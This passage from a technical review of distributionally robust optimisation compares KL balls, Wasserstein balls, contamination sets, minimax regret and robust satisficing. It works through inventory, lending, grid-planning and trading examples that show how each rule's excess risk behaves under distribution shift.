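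In the test of the method, a retailer orders five products at 1 per unit before seeing demand. A lost sale costs 100 per unit, so the best order is near the 99th percentile of demand. The records covered between 16 and 128 periods, and the test distribution differed from the one that generated them in one of four ways. Each method was allowed to raise the cost by at most 5 percentage points over the nominal rule when there was no shift. The table gives the median cost above the optimum, in percent, with 16 periods of records and then with 128.

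| Method | Demand level rises | Shocks have heavier tails | Shocks hit other products | Shocks hit all products together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal rule on the record | 643 / 129 | 154 / 88 | 434 / 98 | 244 / 39 |
| KL ball around the record | 647 / 141 | 155 / 89 | 435 / 111 | 227 / 39 |
| Wasserstein ball around the record | 80 / 24 | 39 / 45 | 92 / 30 | 154 / 18 |
| KL ball around a log-normal model | 52 / 35 | 52 / 56 | 47 / 35 | 31 / 15 |
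| KL ball around a Gaussian model | 229 / 250 | 104 / 107 | 158 / 174 | 49 / 51 |

The KL ball around the record was almost useless, as the calculation with 0.99ⁿ suggests. Around a log-normal model, the same kind of ball cut the cost by two thirds or more in every column with 16 records. With 128 records, the Wasserstein ball did better in three of the four columns. The results depend heavily on the centre of the ball. With 128 records, centring it on a Gaussian model, whose tail is too light for these data, did worse in every column than the nominal rule on the raw record.

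Much of the gain came from the sampling. With 16 records and a rise in demand, the decision from a ball around a neural density model cost 52% more than the optimum when the scenarios came from a distribution fitted to the costly region, and 229% more when Brenner and Amin only resampled the model's own draws. Both used the same number of cost evaluations. The best row of the table also has a theoretical problem. Lost sales cost a fixed amount per unit, so under a log-normal model the exact worst case is infinite at every radius unless demand has a cap. The method gives finite answers because it uses finitely many scenarios.

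Their second test was to plan power plants, batteries and transmission for 20 zones of the Texas grid. The shortest record was every second day of one year between 2001 and 2010, and the shifted test year was 2020. The worst days of 2020 combined high demand with little wind and sun, a pattern already present in the record. At all 15 combinations of settings, the ball around the learned model gave cheaper plans for 2020 than a KL ball centred on record days that had been moved towards higher cost. The plans were cheaper by $2.3 billion to $6.5 billion a year with the shortest record and by $0.07 billion to $0.76 billion a year with five years of data.

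Brenner and Amin give up the finite-sample guarantees of balls around the record and choose the radius empirically. Their ball contains P only if ρ is at least D, now the divergence of P from the fitted model, and D can't be determined from the record. If D is finite but larger than ρ, the linear bound W(d) + μ(D − ρ) still holds, provided that the worst case is finite. D can also be infinite, because the grid model limits each variable to its range in the record and so gives zero probability to any demand above the highest on record.

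### Contamination inside a bulk set

Chen and colleagues replace the ball by a contamination set, an idea from robust statistics. It contains every mixture

(1 − ε)P0 + εR,

where the contaminating distribution R can be anything. New outcomes are then cheap. If one applicant in a thousand has no credit file and nothing else changes, ε = 0.001 is enough. But every event must keep at least a share 1 − ε of its nominal probability. If the lender stops receiving applications from a region that supplied 2% of them, no ε below 1 is large enough, although the KL divergence is only 0.02.

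The worst-case risk over this set is (1 − ε) times the nominal risk plus ε times the highest possible loss, so it is infinite when the loss is unbounded. Chen and colleagues therefore confine both the centre and the contamination to a bulk set, a region that holds most of the data. They choose its shape, such as an ellipsoid, from one part of the sample and its size from another, so that with confidence 1 − δ the region has probability at least 1 − γ under the training distribution. This requires γ to be at least √(log(2/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of cases in the second part. For γ = δ = 0.05, m must be at least 738.

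Their guarantee covers deployment distributions that contaminate the training distribution both inside and outside the bulk. For a nonnegative loss with a finite second moment, it says that with confidence 1 − δ every decision satisfies

R(d; P) ≤ (1 − ε′)A + ε′H + M√s.

Here A and H are the average loss under the centre and the highest loss, both within the bulk. M is the root-mean-square loss under P, and s is an upper limit on the probability that P gives to outcomes outside the bulk. The effective tolerance ε′ combines the error in the centre with the contamination that falls inside the bulk. If the learner's ε is smaller than ε′, subtracting the learner's own worst case shows that the overshoot is at most

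(ε′ − ε)(H − A) + M√s.

A tolerance that is too small weakens the guarantee gradually. The last term may not be small, since an s of 0.05 adds 22% of M. The learner cannot compute the bound from training data, because ε′, M and s depend on P. If the centre is a raw sample of continuous data, ε′ reaches 1, because the sample points have probability zero under the true distribution. The theorem excludes that case, so the learner needs a smooth centre.

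Chen and colleagues tested the method on an inventory problem with heavy-tailed demand and occasional surges. When surges made up 10% or 20% of the test data, the method gave the best trade-off between the mean and variance of cost. Without surges, a large ε made the decisions too conservative. They also predicted house prices in western California from data on the east, with a mean error of about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a Wasserstein method and $127,000 for the nominal rule.

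In a test on classifying online comments, a version of the method that adds contamination to a set of group mixtures had 51.6% accuracy on the worst group. The group mixtures alone had 45.6%, a chi-square ball had 24.7% and the nominal rule had 2.2%. Most of the advantage over the chi-square ball therefore came from knowing the groups.

### Shifts in a known direction

A learner who knows something about the shift can also shrink the set. Hu and colleagues did so for classifiers by letting only group shares change. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, start with a rough estimate, w0, of the density ratio, which measures how much more or less common each kind of case will become. The lender could get this estimate by comparing a few applications from the new market with the old records. Gui and colleagues use only the order of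 the w0 values, assuming that the true ratio never falls as w0 rises. They also assume that the distribution of outcomes for each kind of applicant stays the same.

They prove that the worst case over a KL ball with this restriction equals the ordinary worst case for a modified loss. This is the nondecreasing function of w0 closest to the original loss in mean square, and the learner can compute it quickly by isotonic regression.

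Suppose the lender sorts applicants into three equally large bands, from lowest to highest w0, with default rates of 2%, 5% and 8%. At ρ = 0.05, the worst-case risk of the unsecured loan is 0.058. The ordinary ball gives 0.132, because its adversary can also put extra weight on borrowers who default. If the default rates are reversed, so that w0 is highest in the safest band, the closest nondecreasing function is constant at 5% and the worst-case risk is 0.050. In both cases the lender chooses the unsecured loan. A default rate of 20% in the new market would still break the guarantee, because no band has a default rate above 8%.

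The assumption about order can fail too. Let w be the true density ratio, let L stand for the average loss given an applicant's characteristics, and write w° and L° for their closest nondecreasing functions of w0. As long as the true shift satisfies the KL limit, Gui and colleagues show that

R(d; P) ≤ restricted worst-case risk + E0[(w − w°)(L − L°)].

The correction is zero if either w or L is nondecreasing in w0. In the second lending example, suppose that the band with 8% defaults grows by 30% and the band with 2% defaults shrinks by 30%, the opposite of what w0 predicted. The true risk is then 0.056, which exceeds the guaranteed 0.050 by exactly the correction, 0.006. If the divergence D also exceeds ρ, the learner can add a further μ(D − ρ), where μ is the multiplier for L°. This works because the same bound holds at radius D and worst-case risk is concave in the radius.

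Gui and colleagues applied the method to predicting wine quality. They trained on white wines, tested on red ones, and aimed for intervals that contain the true score 90% of the time. Coverage fell short of 90% for uncorrected intervals and for intervals that were computed as if w0 were exact. With the ordinary KL ball, coverage approached 100% before the radius reached 0.1, and the intervals became very wide. The restricted ball reached 90% without a large increase in width and was less sensitive to the radius. But it used 50 unlabelled red wines, which the ordinary ball did not. The method evaluates a model that has already been trained, and Gui and colleagues leave its use in choosing decisions for later work.

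### Sets that move outcomes

Wasserstein balls allow outcomes to move, so they can contain distributions with support that P0 lacks. If the loss changes by at most H per unit of distance, the worst-case risk over a ball of radius ε is at most the nominal risk plus Hε, which is finite even for a heavy-tailed loss if its mean is finite. If P lies at distance w > ε, its risk exceeds that worst case by at most H(w − ε). However, the learner must choose how to measure distance between outcomes, and an outcome close to those under P0 can still be implausible. In the Texas study, moving record days towards higher cost produced demand up to 2.4 times the highest in the record decade. Computation can also be slow. In the inventory test by Chen and colleagues, an outlier-robust Wasserstein method took 23.5 seconds, against 1.7 for a KL ball around the sample.

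Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, correct a Wasserstein ball using fresh data from the population where the learner will act. They find each new outcome's percentile in the model's forecast. If the forecasts are right, these percentiles are uniform. If, for example, a quarter of power outages last longer than the model's 90th percentile, its 75th percentile is too low, and the correction raises it to the old 90th. They fit a map that makes this correction across the whole range of outcomes and apply it to every distribution in the ball. For a KL ball, this would change only the centre, because a one-to-one map of the outcomes doesn't change KL divergences.

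For a single numerical outcome in an interval of length Δ, they show that the corrected set contains P with probability at least 1 − α if its radius is

Δ[r + √(log(4/α)/(2m))],

where r bounds the error in the estimated distribution of percentiles and m is the number of scenarios. With outages capped at 48 hours, r = 0.05, α = 0.1 and m = 1,000, the radius is about 4.5 hours. The set also limits the excess risk of the chosen decision to H times the radius plus a term for the distortion from the map. Both go to zero with more data if the estimated map settles down to a continuous one. Refitting a model from the wrong family has no such guarantee. If the best member of the family is at distance c from the truth, no valid radius can fall below c, however many records the learner collects.

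The guarantee applies to the population that supplied the fresh data. If that population later shifts by a distance w, the risk of the chosen decision and the risk of the best one each change by at most Hw, so the bound on excess risk rises by at most 2Hw.

In simulations with a simple change of location, refitting eventually did about as well as the corrected ball, but the corrected ball did better when the model had the wrong variance or tail. Zhou and colleagues also planned for power outages in Indianapolis month by month from 2017, starting from a model fitted to data from 2014 to 2016. Over most of the period, the corrected methods came closer to the cost of planning with perfect foresight than the fixed or refitted Wasserstein ball did. These methods included a nominal rule that used the corrected forecast and no ball, so much of the benefit came from fixing the centre.

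### Minimising the worst excess risk

All of these methods still judge a decision by its worst-case risk, which can be high for reasons that no decision affects. Suppose a learner must make one prediction x for two groups and loses the squared error. Outcomes in the noisy group have mean 0 and variance 1, and every outcome in the quiet group is 1. The groups are equally common under P0, and only their shares can change. A KL radius of 0.02 lets the noisy group's share q range from 0.4 to 0.6. The risk is

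q(1 + x²) + (1 − q)(1 − x)²,

so the best prediction is 1 − q and the excess risk is (x − 1 + q)².

For any positive x, the noisy group has the larger loss, so the adversary raises q to 0.6 and the robust rule gives x = 0.4. If q turns out to be 0.4, this choice has an excess risk of 0.04. The nominal rule gives x = 0.5, with an excess risk of at most 0.01 anywhere in the set. The noise adds 1 to the noisy group's loss whatever the learner predicts, but without it the robust rule would also give x = 0.5.

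Agarwal and Zhang (2022) propose minimising the worst excess risk instead, an approach called minimax regret optimisation. For each decision, the learner computes

G(d) = max over Q in the set of { R(d; Q) − min over d′ of R(d′; Q) }

and picks the decision with the smallest G. Unavoidable noise cancels in the difference, so in the example the rule picks 0.5.

If P is in the set, the excess risk of the chosen decision g is at most G(g), which the learner can compute in advance. No other rule can guarantee a lower excess risk over the whole set. For a KL ball and a loss in [0, B], G(g) is at most √2·B·√ρ, because the nominal rule's worst-case excess risk is within that bound.

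Outside the set, the guarantee weakens twice as fast as the robust rule's guarantee on risk. Moving from a member Q to P can raise the risk of g by B·TV(P, Q) and lower the best achievable risk by the same amount, so

excess risk of g ≤ G(g) + 2B·TV(P, Q).

If Q is the mixture with weight ρ/D on P and the rest on P0, the limit is √2·B·√D·(1 + √(ρ/D) − ρ/D). This limit is at most a quarter above the nominal rule's bound, and the robust rule's bound is at most an eighth above the nominal rule's.

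The lender's choice depends heavily on the objective. With ρ = 0.05, the default rate can range from almost zero to 13.2%. The unsecured loan's excess risk is at most 0.032, while the secured loan's is about 0.10 when almost nobody defaults. Minimax regret therefore picks the unsecured loan. It switches to the secured loan only when ρ reaches 0.140 and the ball includes a default rate of 20%, whereas the robust rule switches at ρ = 0.021. A bank that could not survive a loss of 0.132 per applicant would still have reason to prefer the robust rule.

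Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose the set contains two distributions, and decision A has risks of 0 and 0.30 under them while decision B has 0.20 under both. The worst excess risk is 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, so the learner picks A. Adding a third decision with risks of 0.50 and 0.05 raises the worst excess risk of A to 0.25 and leaves that of B at 0.20. The learner then switches to B, although the risks of A and B are unchanged. The worst-case risks of A and B don't depend on the third option.

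To compute G over a KL ball, the learner can apply the worst-case formula to the difference between two losses:

G(d) = max over d′ of min over μ > 0 of { μ log E0[exp((L(d, Z) − L(d′, Z))/μ)] + μρ }.

Taking differences between losses can also remove the problem of heavy tails. Suppose a firm pays 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit it is short, and demand is log-normal. Every order then has infinite worst-case risk. But the losses of two orders differ by at most 8 times the difference between the orders, so if the range of possible orders is bounded, the worst-case excess risk is finite at every radius. A ball around a raw sample still excludes outcomes that are not in the sample.

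With 100 possible decisions, the learner must solve 9,900 of these one-variable problems, one for each ordered pair, compared with 100 for the robust rule. With a continuous range of decisions and a convex loss, G is still convex in d, but it is harder to evaluate because excess risk is convex in Q, and maximising a convex function over a ball can require comparing many local maxima. The robust rule avoids this difficulty because risk is linear in Q.

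## How excess risk grows as the truth moves away

The bounds so far are upper limits on each rule's excess risk, and the actual value can be far lower. In a problem simple enough to solve exactly, the learner can compute that value for every rule and every shift.

### Choosing an exposure

A trader decides how many units x ≥ 0 of an asset to hold. The position earns ax on average, costs kx²/2 to trade, and carries a random loss of z per unit, so the total loss is

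L(x, z) = −ax + kx²/2 + xz.

Under P0, z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Under P its mean is m and its variance is still 1, so D = m²/2. The shift is harmful if m is positive and benign if m is negative. The risk under P is −ax + kx²/2 + mx, which is lowest at x = (a − m)/k, and completing the square gives

excess risk of x = (k/2)(x − (a − m)/k)².

The nominal rule minimises −ax + kx²/2 and chooses a/k. The loss is linear in a Gaussian variable, so by the formula that Kuhn and colleagues prove, the robust rule adds √(2ρ) times the loss's standard deviation, x. It therefore minimises −ax + kx²/2 + √(2ρ)x and chooses (a − √(2ρ))/k. The penalty rule instead adds x²/(2μ) to the nominal objective and chooses a/(k + 1/μ). These formulas assume that a is larger than both √(2ρ) and m, so that every choice is positive.

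Substituting the choices into the excess risk gives

nominal rule: D/k for a shift in either direction;

robust rule: (√D − √ρ)²/k for a harmful shift and (√D + √ρ)²/k for a benign one.

With a = k = 1 and ρ = 0.02, the nominal rule holds 1 unit and the robust rule holds 0.8. Their excess risks are:

| D | Nominal, either direction | Robust, harmful shift | Robust, benign shift | Robust, average of the two |
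| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The penalty rule also holds 0.8 units if μ is 4, the multiplier at the robust rule's choice. Robust satisficing with KL divergence holds the same amount if its target τ is −0.40, slightly worse than the lowest nominal risk of −0.50. Its constraint is −ax + kx²/2 + x²/(2F) ≤ τ, where F is the fragility, and F is smallest at x = −2τ/a. The robust columns of the table therefore describe all three rules at these settings.

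### The break-even point

For a harmful shift, the robust rule has lower excess risk than the nominal rule when (√D − √ρ)² < D, or equivalently ρ < 4D. This means the mean must shift by more than half the amount the ball guards against. The robust rule can therefore have lower excess risk even when the truth is far outside its ball. At D = 0.18, nine times the radius, its excess risk is less than half the nominal rule's. Its relative advantage shrinks as the truth moves farther away, and at a hundred times the radius its excess risk would be 81% of the nominal rule's.

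Once m exceeds a, the best choice is to hold nothing, and the formulas change. At m = 2, the nominal rule has an excess risk of 1.5 and the robust rule 1.12. As m increases further, each rule's excess risk grows at a rate proportional to its position, so the robust rule's excess risk approaches 80% of the nominal rule's.

If harmful and benign shifts of the same size are equally likely, the robust rule's average excess risk is (D + ρ)/k, so it loses to the nominal rule by ρ/k whatever the size of the shift. To win on average, it needs the probability of a harmful shift to exceed

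1/2 + (1/4)√(ρ/D).

If shifts in the mean are all the same size, the robust rule wins on average when more than 75% of them are downward if D equals ρ, or more than 62.5% if D is four times ρ. If the shifts vary in size, the robust rule wins on average when √(2ρ) is less than twice the average downward shift, counting upward shifts as negative, so large shifts that cancel out on average give no reason to hold less.

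A trader could instead hold the optimistic position, (a + √(2ρ))/k, which is the best choice if the distribution changes in the trader's favour. This rule has the same average excess risk as the robust rule when the two directions are equally likely, and it does better when the shift is favourable. But over the ball of radius 0.02, a harmful shift can add 0.24 to the risk of the optimistic position, compared with 0.20 for the nominal one and 0.16 for the robust one. Gotoh and colleagues show more generally that, in smooth problems, optimistic decisions are always more sensitive to the worst shifts than the nominal decision is.

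Some shifts have a large D but no effect on risk. If the standard deviation of z doubles and its mean stays at 0, D is 0.81, about forty times the radius, but every position has the same risk as before. The nominal rule then has no excess risk, and the robust rule has an excess risk of 0.02.

With several assets, the direction of the shift matters even more. Suppose that the losses on the assets are independent with variance 1, that trading costs are the same for each, and that positions can be negative. The ball then adds √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the whole portfolio, and the robust rule shrinks the nominal portfolio without changing its proportions. If c is the cosine of the angle between the shift and the nominal portfolio, the robust rule's excess risk is

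(D + ρ − 2c√(Dρ))/k,

which is below the nominal rule's only if c is greater than (1/2)√(ρ/D). For a shift in a random direction with D equal to ρ, the probability of this is one half with one asset, one third with two, and about 6% with ten. A KL ball mainly helps if there is a reason to expect losses on the positions the trader actually holds.

### Linear growth and square-root growth

The nominal rule's excess risk grows in proportion to D here, while the general bound for bounded losses, √2·B·√D, grows with the square root of D, so the bound is much larger than the actual excess risk when D is small. The bound is loose because it adds the sizes of changes in risk that nearly cancel when the nominal choice and the best choice are close together. At a = k = 1 and m = 0.2, the three parts of the nominal rule's excess risk are 0.20, −0.02 and −0.16, which sum to 0.02.

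Excess risk grows as the square root of D when very different decisions have nearly the same nominal risk. Suppose a learner must bet on a coin and loses B if the bet is wrong. The coin is fair under P0, but the fee for betting on heads is negligibly lower, so the nominal rule bets on heads. If the true probability of tails is 0.60, betting on heads has a risk of 0.60B and betting on tails has a risk of 0.40B, so the excess risk is 0.20B. D is 0.0201, and the general bound is 0.2007B. As the true probability of tails approaches one half, the ratio of the excess risk to the bound approaches 1, so no constant smaller than √2 would hold for every problem.

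The robust rule also bets on heads, at any radius too small for the adversary to make a loss certain, because the ball treats the two sides alike. It differs from the nominal rule only when the learner has a safe alternative. If the learner can decline to bet and take a fixed loss of 0.501B, the robust rule with ρ = 0.02 declines, because either bet could have a risk of about 0.60B. Its excess risk is then 0.101B whichever side the coin favours, while the nominal rule's is either 0.20B or zero. If the coin is equally likely to favour either side, avoiding the possible 0.20B raises the average excess risk by 0.001B.

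### Bounds in Wasserstein distance

In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) bound the excess risk of three rules under a given true distribution: empirical risk minimisation, the robust rule over a Wasserstein ball, and robust satisficing. They measure shifts by Wasserstein distance.

As before, w is the Wasserstein distance between P0 and P, and H is the most that any loss can change per unit of distance between outcomes (the Lipschitz constant). Let J0 and J be the lowest achievable risks under P0 and P. With unlimited data from P0, the bounds are:

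| Rule | Upper bound on excess risk |
| --- | --- |
| Nominal | Hw + (J0 − J) |
| Robust, radius ε | H·max(w − ε, 0) + Λ + (J0 − J) |
| Satisficing, tolerance θ | Fw + θ + (J0 − J) |

Here Λ is the nominal choice's worst-case risk over the ball minus its nominal risk. The tolerance θ is the gap between the satisficing target and J0, and F is again the fragility, which never exceeds H.

Moving from P0 to P raises the risk of the nominal choice from J0 to at most J0 + Hw. The robust rule's worst-case risk is no higher than the nominal choice's, which is J0 + Λ, and its risk under P overshoots its worst-case risk by at most H(w − ε). The satisficing constraint directly limits the risk under P to J0 + θ + Fw. Subtracting J from each bound gives the table.

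The difference J0 − J, which Li and colleagues call the environment gap, doesn't depend on which rule is used. If the shift raises the best achievable risk, the gap is negative and lowers all three bounds. If the shift makes a much better decision available, the gap is positive, because a learner who cannot see that decision misses it. The bound for the robust rule in performative prediction left out a similar term. The gap is at most Hw, so the nominal rule's excess risk is at most 2Hw, the Wasserstein counterpart of 2B·TV.

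The bounds show the tradeoffs of adding robustness. A larger radius shortens the distance left outside the ball but raises Λ, and a larger tolerance lowers the fragility but raises θ. The earlier satisficing bound that Li and colleagues proved in 2024 only got worse as the tolerance increased, so it couldn't represent the benefit of a larger tolerance.

The new bounds also depend less on the number of variables. The 2024 proof required the sample to be close to P0 in Wasserstein distance, and with ten variables, halving that distance takes about 1,024 times as many records. The new proof only requires average losses in the sample to be close to those under P0, and halving that gap takes four times as many records.

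The robust bound's sampling error includes a large term that the nominal bound lacks, 72·H·diam/√n, where diam is the greatest distance between two outcomes. The smaller shift term can lower the robust bound by at most H·diam, so with fewer than about 5,200 records the robust bound is never below the nominal bound, whatever the shift.

### Same choice, different bound

Li and colleagues use a small example to show that the nominal bound can be exact. A learner chooses x between 0 and 1 and loses |1 − xz|. Under P0, z is always 1, so the nominal rule picks x = 1 and loses nothing. Here H is 1, and the excess risk of this choice equals w + (J0 − J) for every true distribution on the allowed interval. So no coefficient smaller than H would work in general.

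The robust rule picks x = 1 as well for every radius below 1, since its worst-case loss is 1 − x(1 − ε). The satisficing rule with tolerance θ picks x = 1 − θ and has fragility 1 − θ. With ε = 0.5 and θ = 0.6, if z is always equal to some other value under P, the results are:

| True value of z | Excess risk, nominal and robust | Nominal bound | Robust bound | Excess risk, satisficing | Satisficing bound |
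| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The robust bound is never below the nominal bound here. Its shift term is smaller, but Λ equals Hε and cancels that reduction. In general, for ε up to w, the robust bound is lower than the nominal bound by Hε − Λ, which is positive only if the nominal choice is less sensitive to the shifts in the ball than H allows.

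Satisficing does much better than the other two rules when z is 2 or more, but it has a loss of 0.6 when nothing changes. No radius would lead the robust rule to that compromise. At a radius of exactly 1, all values of x are equally good under that rule, and above 1 it gives x = 0.

### Why a lower bound is not a better rule

Li and colleagues infer from the smaller shift terms in the robust methods' upper bounds that these methods can improve on empirical risk minimisation after a shift. However, a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller excess risk, because a rule's excess risk can be anywhere below its bound.

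In the exposure example with a = k = 1, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.2 leads to the same position as the KL ball of radius 0.02. Suppose the trader may hold at most 2 units, so that H is 2. If the mean of z shifts by 0.4 in either direction, D is 0.08, and the bounds compare with the actual excess risks as follows:

| Shift | Nominal bound | Nominal, actual | Robust bound | Robust, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
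| Mean loss rises by 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Mean loss falls by 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.18 |

The robust bound is lower by 0.20 in both rows, but the robust rule has the higher excess risk in the second row. If the trader's limit were 3 units, the difference between the bounds would double to 0.40, although neither rule would change its position.

Part of the problem is that H covers positions that neither rule takes. The nominal position is 1 unit, so its loss changes by only 1 per unit of z, and the robust position's loss changes by 0.8. Using these figures in place of H gives bounds of 0.08 for the nominal rule and 0.04 for the robust rule under the harmful shift. The nominal bound is then exact, and the robust rule's advantage now comes from its smaller position. But for the benign shift, the bounds become 0.88 and 0.84, which still rank the rules in the wrong order.

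The exact example with |1 − xz| doesn't settle the ranking either. The nominal rule's excess risk reaches its upper bound there, but the robust rule has the same excess risk. Ranking two rules in a given problem requires their actual excess risks, or a lower bound for one that exceeds the upper bound for the other. Lam's theorem that a ball brings no first-order gain when there is no shift is convincing partly because it compares the excess risks themselves.

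### Knowing the size but not the direction

The three rules often offer the same choices, as the exposure example shows. Much therefore depends on how a learner uses information about the shift to set a radius or a target. Li and colleagues study two kinds of partial information.

In the first case, the learner knows the distance w but not the direction. The robust learner sets the radius to w, and the satisficing learner sets the target to the highest risk the nominal choice could have within that distance. With plenty of data, the extra terms Λ and θ are equal. The ball contains P, so the robust bound has no shift term, while the satisficing bound still includes Fw and is higher by that amount.

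This result compares the robust rule with satisficing and leaves out the nominal rule. In the exposure example, suppose the trader knows that the mean will move by 0.4 but not which way. The robust rule holds 0.6 units, with an excess risk of 0 if the shift is harmful and 0.32 if it is benign. The satisficing rule holds 0.11 units, with excess risks of 0.12 and 0.84. The nominal rule has an excess risk of 0.08 in both cases, which gives it the lowest average of the three rules.

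Li and colleagues tested this case in simulations of a shop that stocks two products. Demand for each is normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. An unsold unit costs 1, a unit of unmet demand costs 3 for one product and 5 for the other, and the shop has room for 105 units. They moved the mean demand in 500 random directions for each size of shift. The robust rule generally had lower losses than satisficing. Satisficing did worse overall than the nominal rule, and its results got worse as the shifts grew. The robust rule improved relative to the nominal rule as the shifts grew, though it still did worse than the nominal rule in some directions.

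The robust rule can gain on average in such a problem because mistakes in the two directions have different costs. Suppose a shop expects demand for exactly 50 units, but demand will be 40 or 60 with equal probability. Each unit short costs 5 and each unsold unit costs 1. Ordering 50 costs 10 if demand is 40 and 50 if demand is 60, an average of 30. A robust rule that guards against both cases orders 56.7 and costs 16.7 either way. In the exposure example, the robust rule loses on average over equal and opposite shifts because excess risk is symmetric around the best position.

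For the simulated robust rule, Li and colleagues used a Wasserstein ball restricted to normal distributions with the original covariances and a different mean. An ordinary Wasserstein ball would have given the nominal order for this kind of loss. The restriction made their ball more like a KL ball around a Gaussian than an ordinary Wasserstein ball is.

### Knowing the direction but not the size

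In the second case, the learner knows the path along which the distribution will move but has to guess how far. The robust learner sets the radius to the distance of the guessed distribution. The satisficing learner sets the target to the nominal choice's risk under that distribution.

The satisficing tolerance θ is then no larger than Λ (apart from sampling error), because Λ allows for the worst distribution in the ball and θ only for the guessed one. Satisficing also has a smaller shift term than the robust rule if the guessed distance is at most (1 − F/H) times the true one. For example, if F is a quarter of H, the guess can be up to 75% of the true distance. The learner cannot check this condition in advance, because it depends on the true distance, and F changes with the guess. If the guess is correct or too high, the robust rule has no shift term, and which bound is lower depends on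 the problem.

In the worst possible direction, however, θ and Λ are equal in large samples, and the robust bound is lower if the guess is correct, too high, or only slightly too low.

The exposure example shows where the advantage of satisficing comes from. Suppose the mean of z really rises by 0.4, which gives the nominal rule an excess risk of 0.08. With a = k = 1, the other rules' excess risks depend on the guess:

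| Guessed rise | Robust | Satisficing, Wasserstein | Satisficing, KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

For a guess of g, the robust rule reduces the position by g. Satisficing reduces it by √(2g) in the Wasserstein version and by 2g in the KL version, until the position reaches zero. Satisficing therefore reduces the position by more than the guess warrants, which helps when the guess is too low and hurts when it is right. Doubling every guess in the robust rule would give the same results as the KL version, as long as the position stayed positive.

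In the simulated shop, the true shift was 16 units, and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times as much. The direction of the shift mattered more than the choice of rule. The robust and satisficing rules both tend to stock more of the product whose shortages cost 5, which leaves less of the limited space for the other product. When demand rose mainly for the product with costlier shortages, both rules could beat the nominal rule if the guess was much too low, and satisficing could then beat the robust rule. The robust rule did better than satisficing when the guess was too high. When demand rose mainly for the other product, the robust rule gained slightly at best with a low guess. Both rules became worse than the nominal rule as the guess increased, and satisficing deteriorated faster than the robust rule.

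### Stocking ten stores

Li and colleagues also studied a larger planning problem, in which a company stocks ten stores with up to 40 units each before it knows demand. Once demand is known, it can move stock between stores, at a cost proportional to distance, or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Initial stock costs 5, 10 or 20 per unit. Demand at each store is normal with mean 20 and variance 50, with negative values set to zero. The vector of mean demands then shifts upward by a Euclidean distance of 4 in a known direction. Split equally, this shift would raise each store's mean from 20 to about 21.3.

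When the guess was too low, the nominal rule ordered too little, and the robust and satisficing rules generally had lower average costs. Satisficing did best when the guess was far too low. When the guess was too high, the ranking depended on the price of initial stock. At a price of 5, the robust rule bought so much that it did much worse than the other two. At a price of 20, it was more cautious and could beat satisficing. Satisficing's orders rose steadily with the guess and could eventually cost more than the nominal rule's.

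The cost breakdown explains the failure at a price of 5. The robust rule's initial orders soon leveled off at a high quantity. At that quantity, the company had almost no costs left to cut after demand became known, so the extra stock was wasted. Advance stock saved money mostly by reducing emergency orders, since moving goods between stores cost comparatively little.

Satisficing usually had the lower cost at the 95th percentile, even in some settings where its average cost was no better. A company that mainly fears expensive weeks might therefore prefer satisficing in those settings, but the bounds on excess risk cover only the average.

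Li and colleagues calculated, for each radius, the satisficing target that would have led to the same orders as the robust rule. The target they had actually derived from the guess was mostly lower than this, and so less cautious, at a price of 5, but mostly higher at 20. The difference in performance came largely from how they converted the guess into a setting, as in the exposure example, except that here the robust rule sometimes overreacts. Both rules used simplified plans for the later decisions to make the calculation manageable, so the costs also reflect that approximation.

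### What carries over to KL divergence

The argument for the robust bound works for a KL ball too. With d0 as the nominal choice and r as the robust one,

excess risk of r ≤ [R(r; P) − W(r)] + [W(d0) − R(d0; P0)] + (J0 − J).

The learner can compute the middle bracket before deployment, because it depends only on the nominal choice and P0. For a small ball it is about √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the nominal choice's loss. The earlier KL bound instead used the best decision under P, which the learner doesn't know. In the exposure example with ρ = 0.02 and a harmful shift of D = 0.08, the new bound is 0.16 + 0.20 − 0.32 = 0.04, while the actual excess risk is 0.02.

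The Wasserstein shift terms do not carry over to KL divergence in the same form. Risk changes by at most H per unit of Wasserstein distance, and the triangle inequality ensures that a shift of w leaves exactly w − ε outside the ball. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. In the earlier Gaussian example with ρ = 0.02 and D = 0.08, the divergence left outside the ball was at most 0.02, whereas D − ρ is 0.06.

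The limit on fragility changes as well. Wasserstein fragility never exceeds H, even with zero tolerance. With KL divergence and a loss in [0, B], it is at most B²/(8θ), by Hoeffding's lemma, and it grows without limit as the tolerance goes to zero unless some decision with the lowest nominal risk has a constant loss. The KL satisficing bound is therefore

B²D/(8θ) + θ + (J0 − J),

which is lowest at θ = B√(D/8). There it equals B√(D/2) + (J0 − J), the same as the nominal rule's bound. This general KL bound gives satisficing no advantage over the nominal rule, although its actual excess risk can be lower, as in the exposure example.

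A shift can also be large by one measure and small by the other. A 16-unit rise in demand for one of the shop's products is eight standard deviations and has a D of about 35, far beyond the range in which the general KL bounds are informative. The shift across the ten stores has a D of only about 0.16. In the |1 − xz| example, every change has infinite D because P0 puts all its probability on one outcome. So a KL ball of any radius contains only P0, and the robust rule is the same as the nominal rule.

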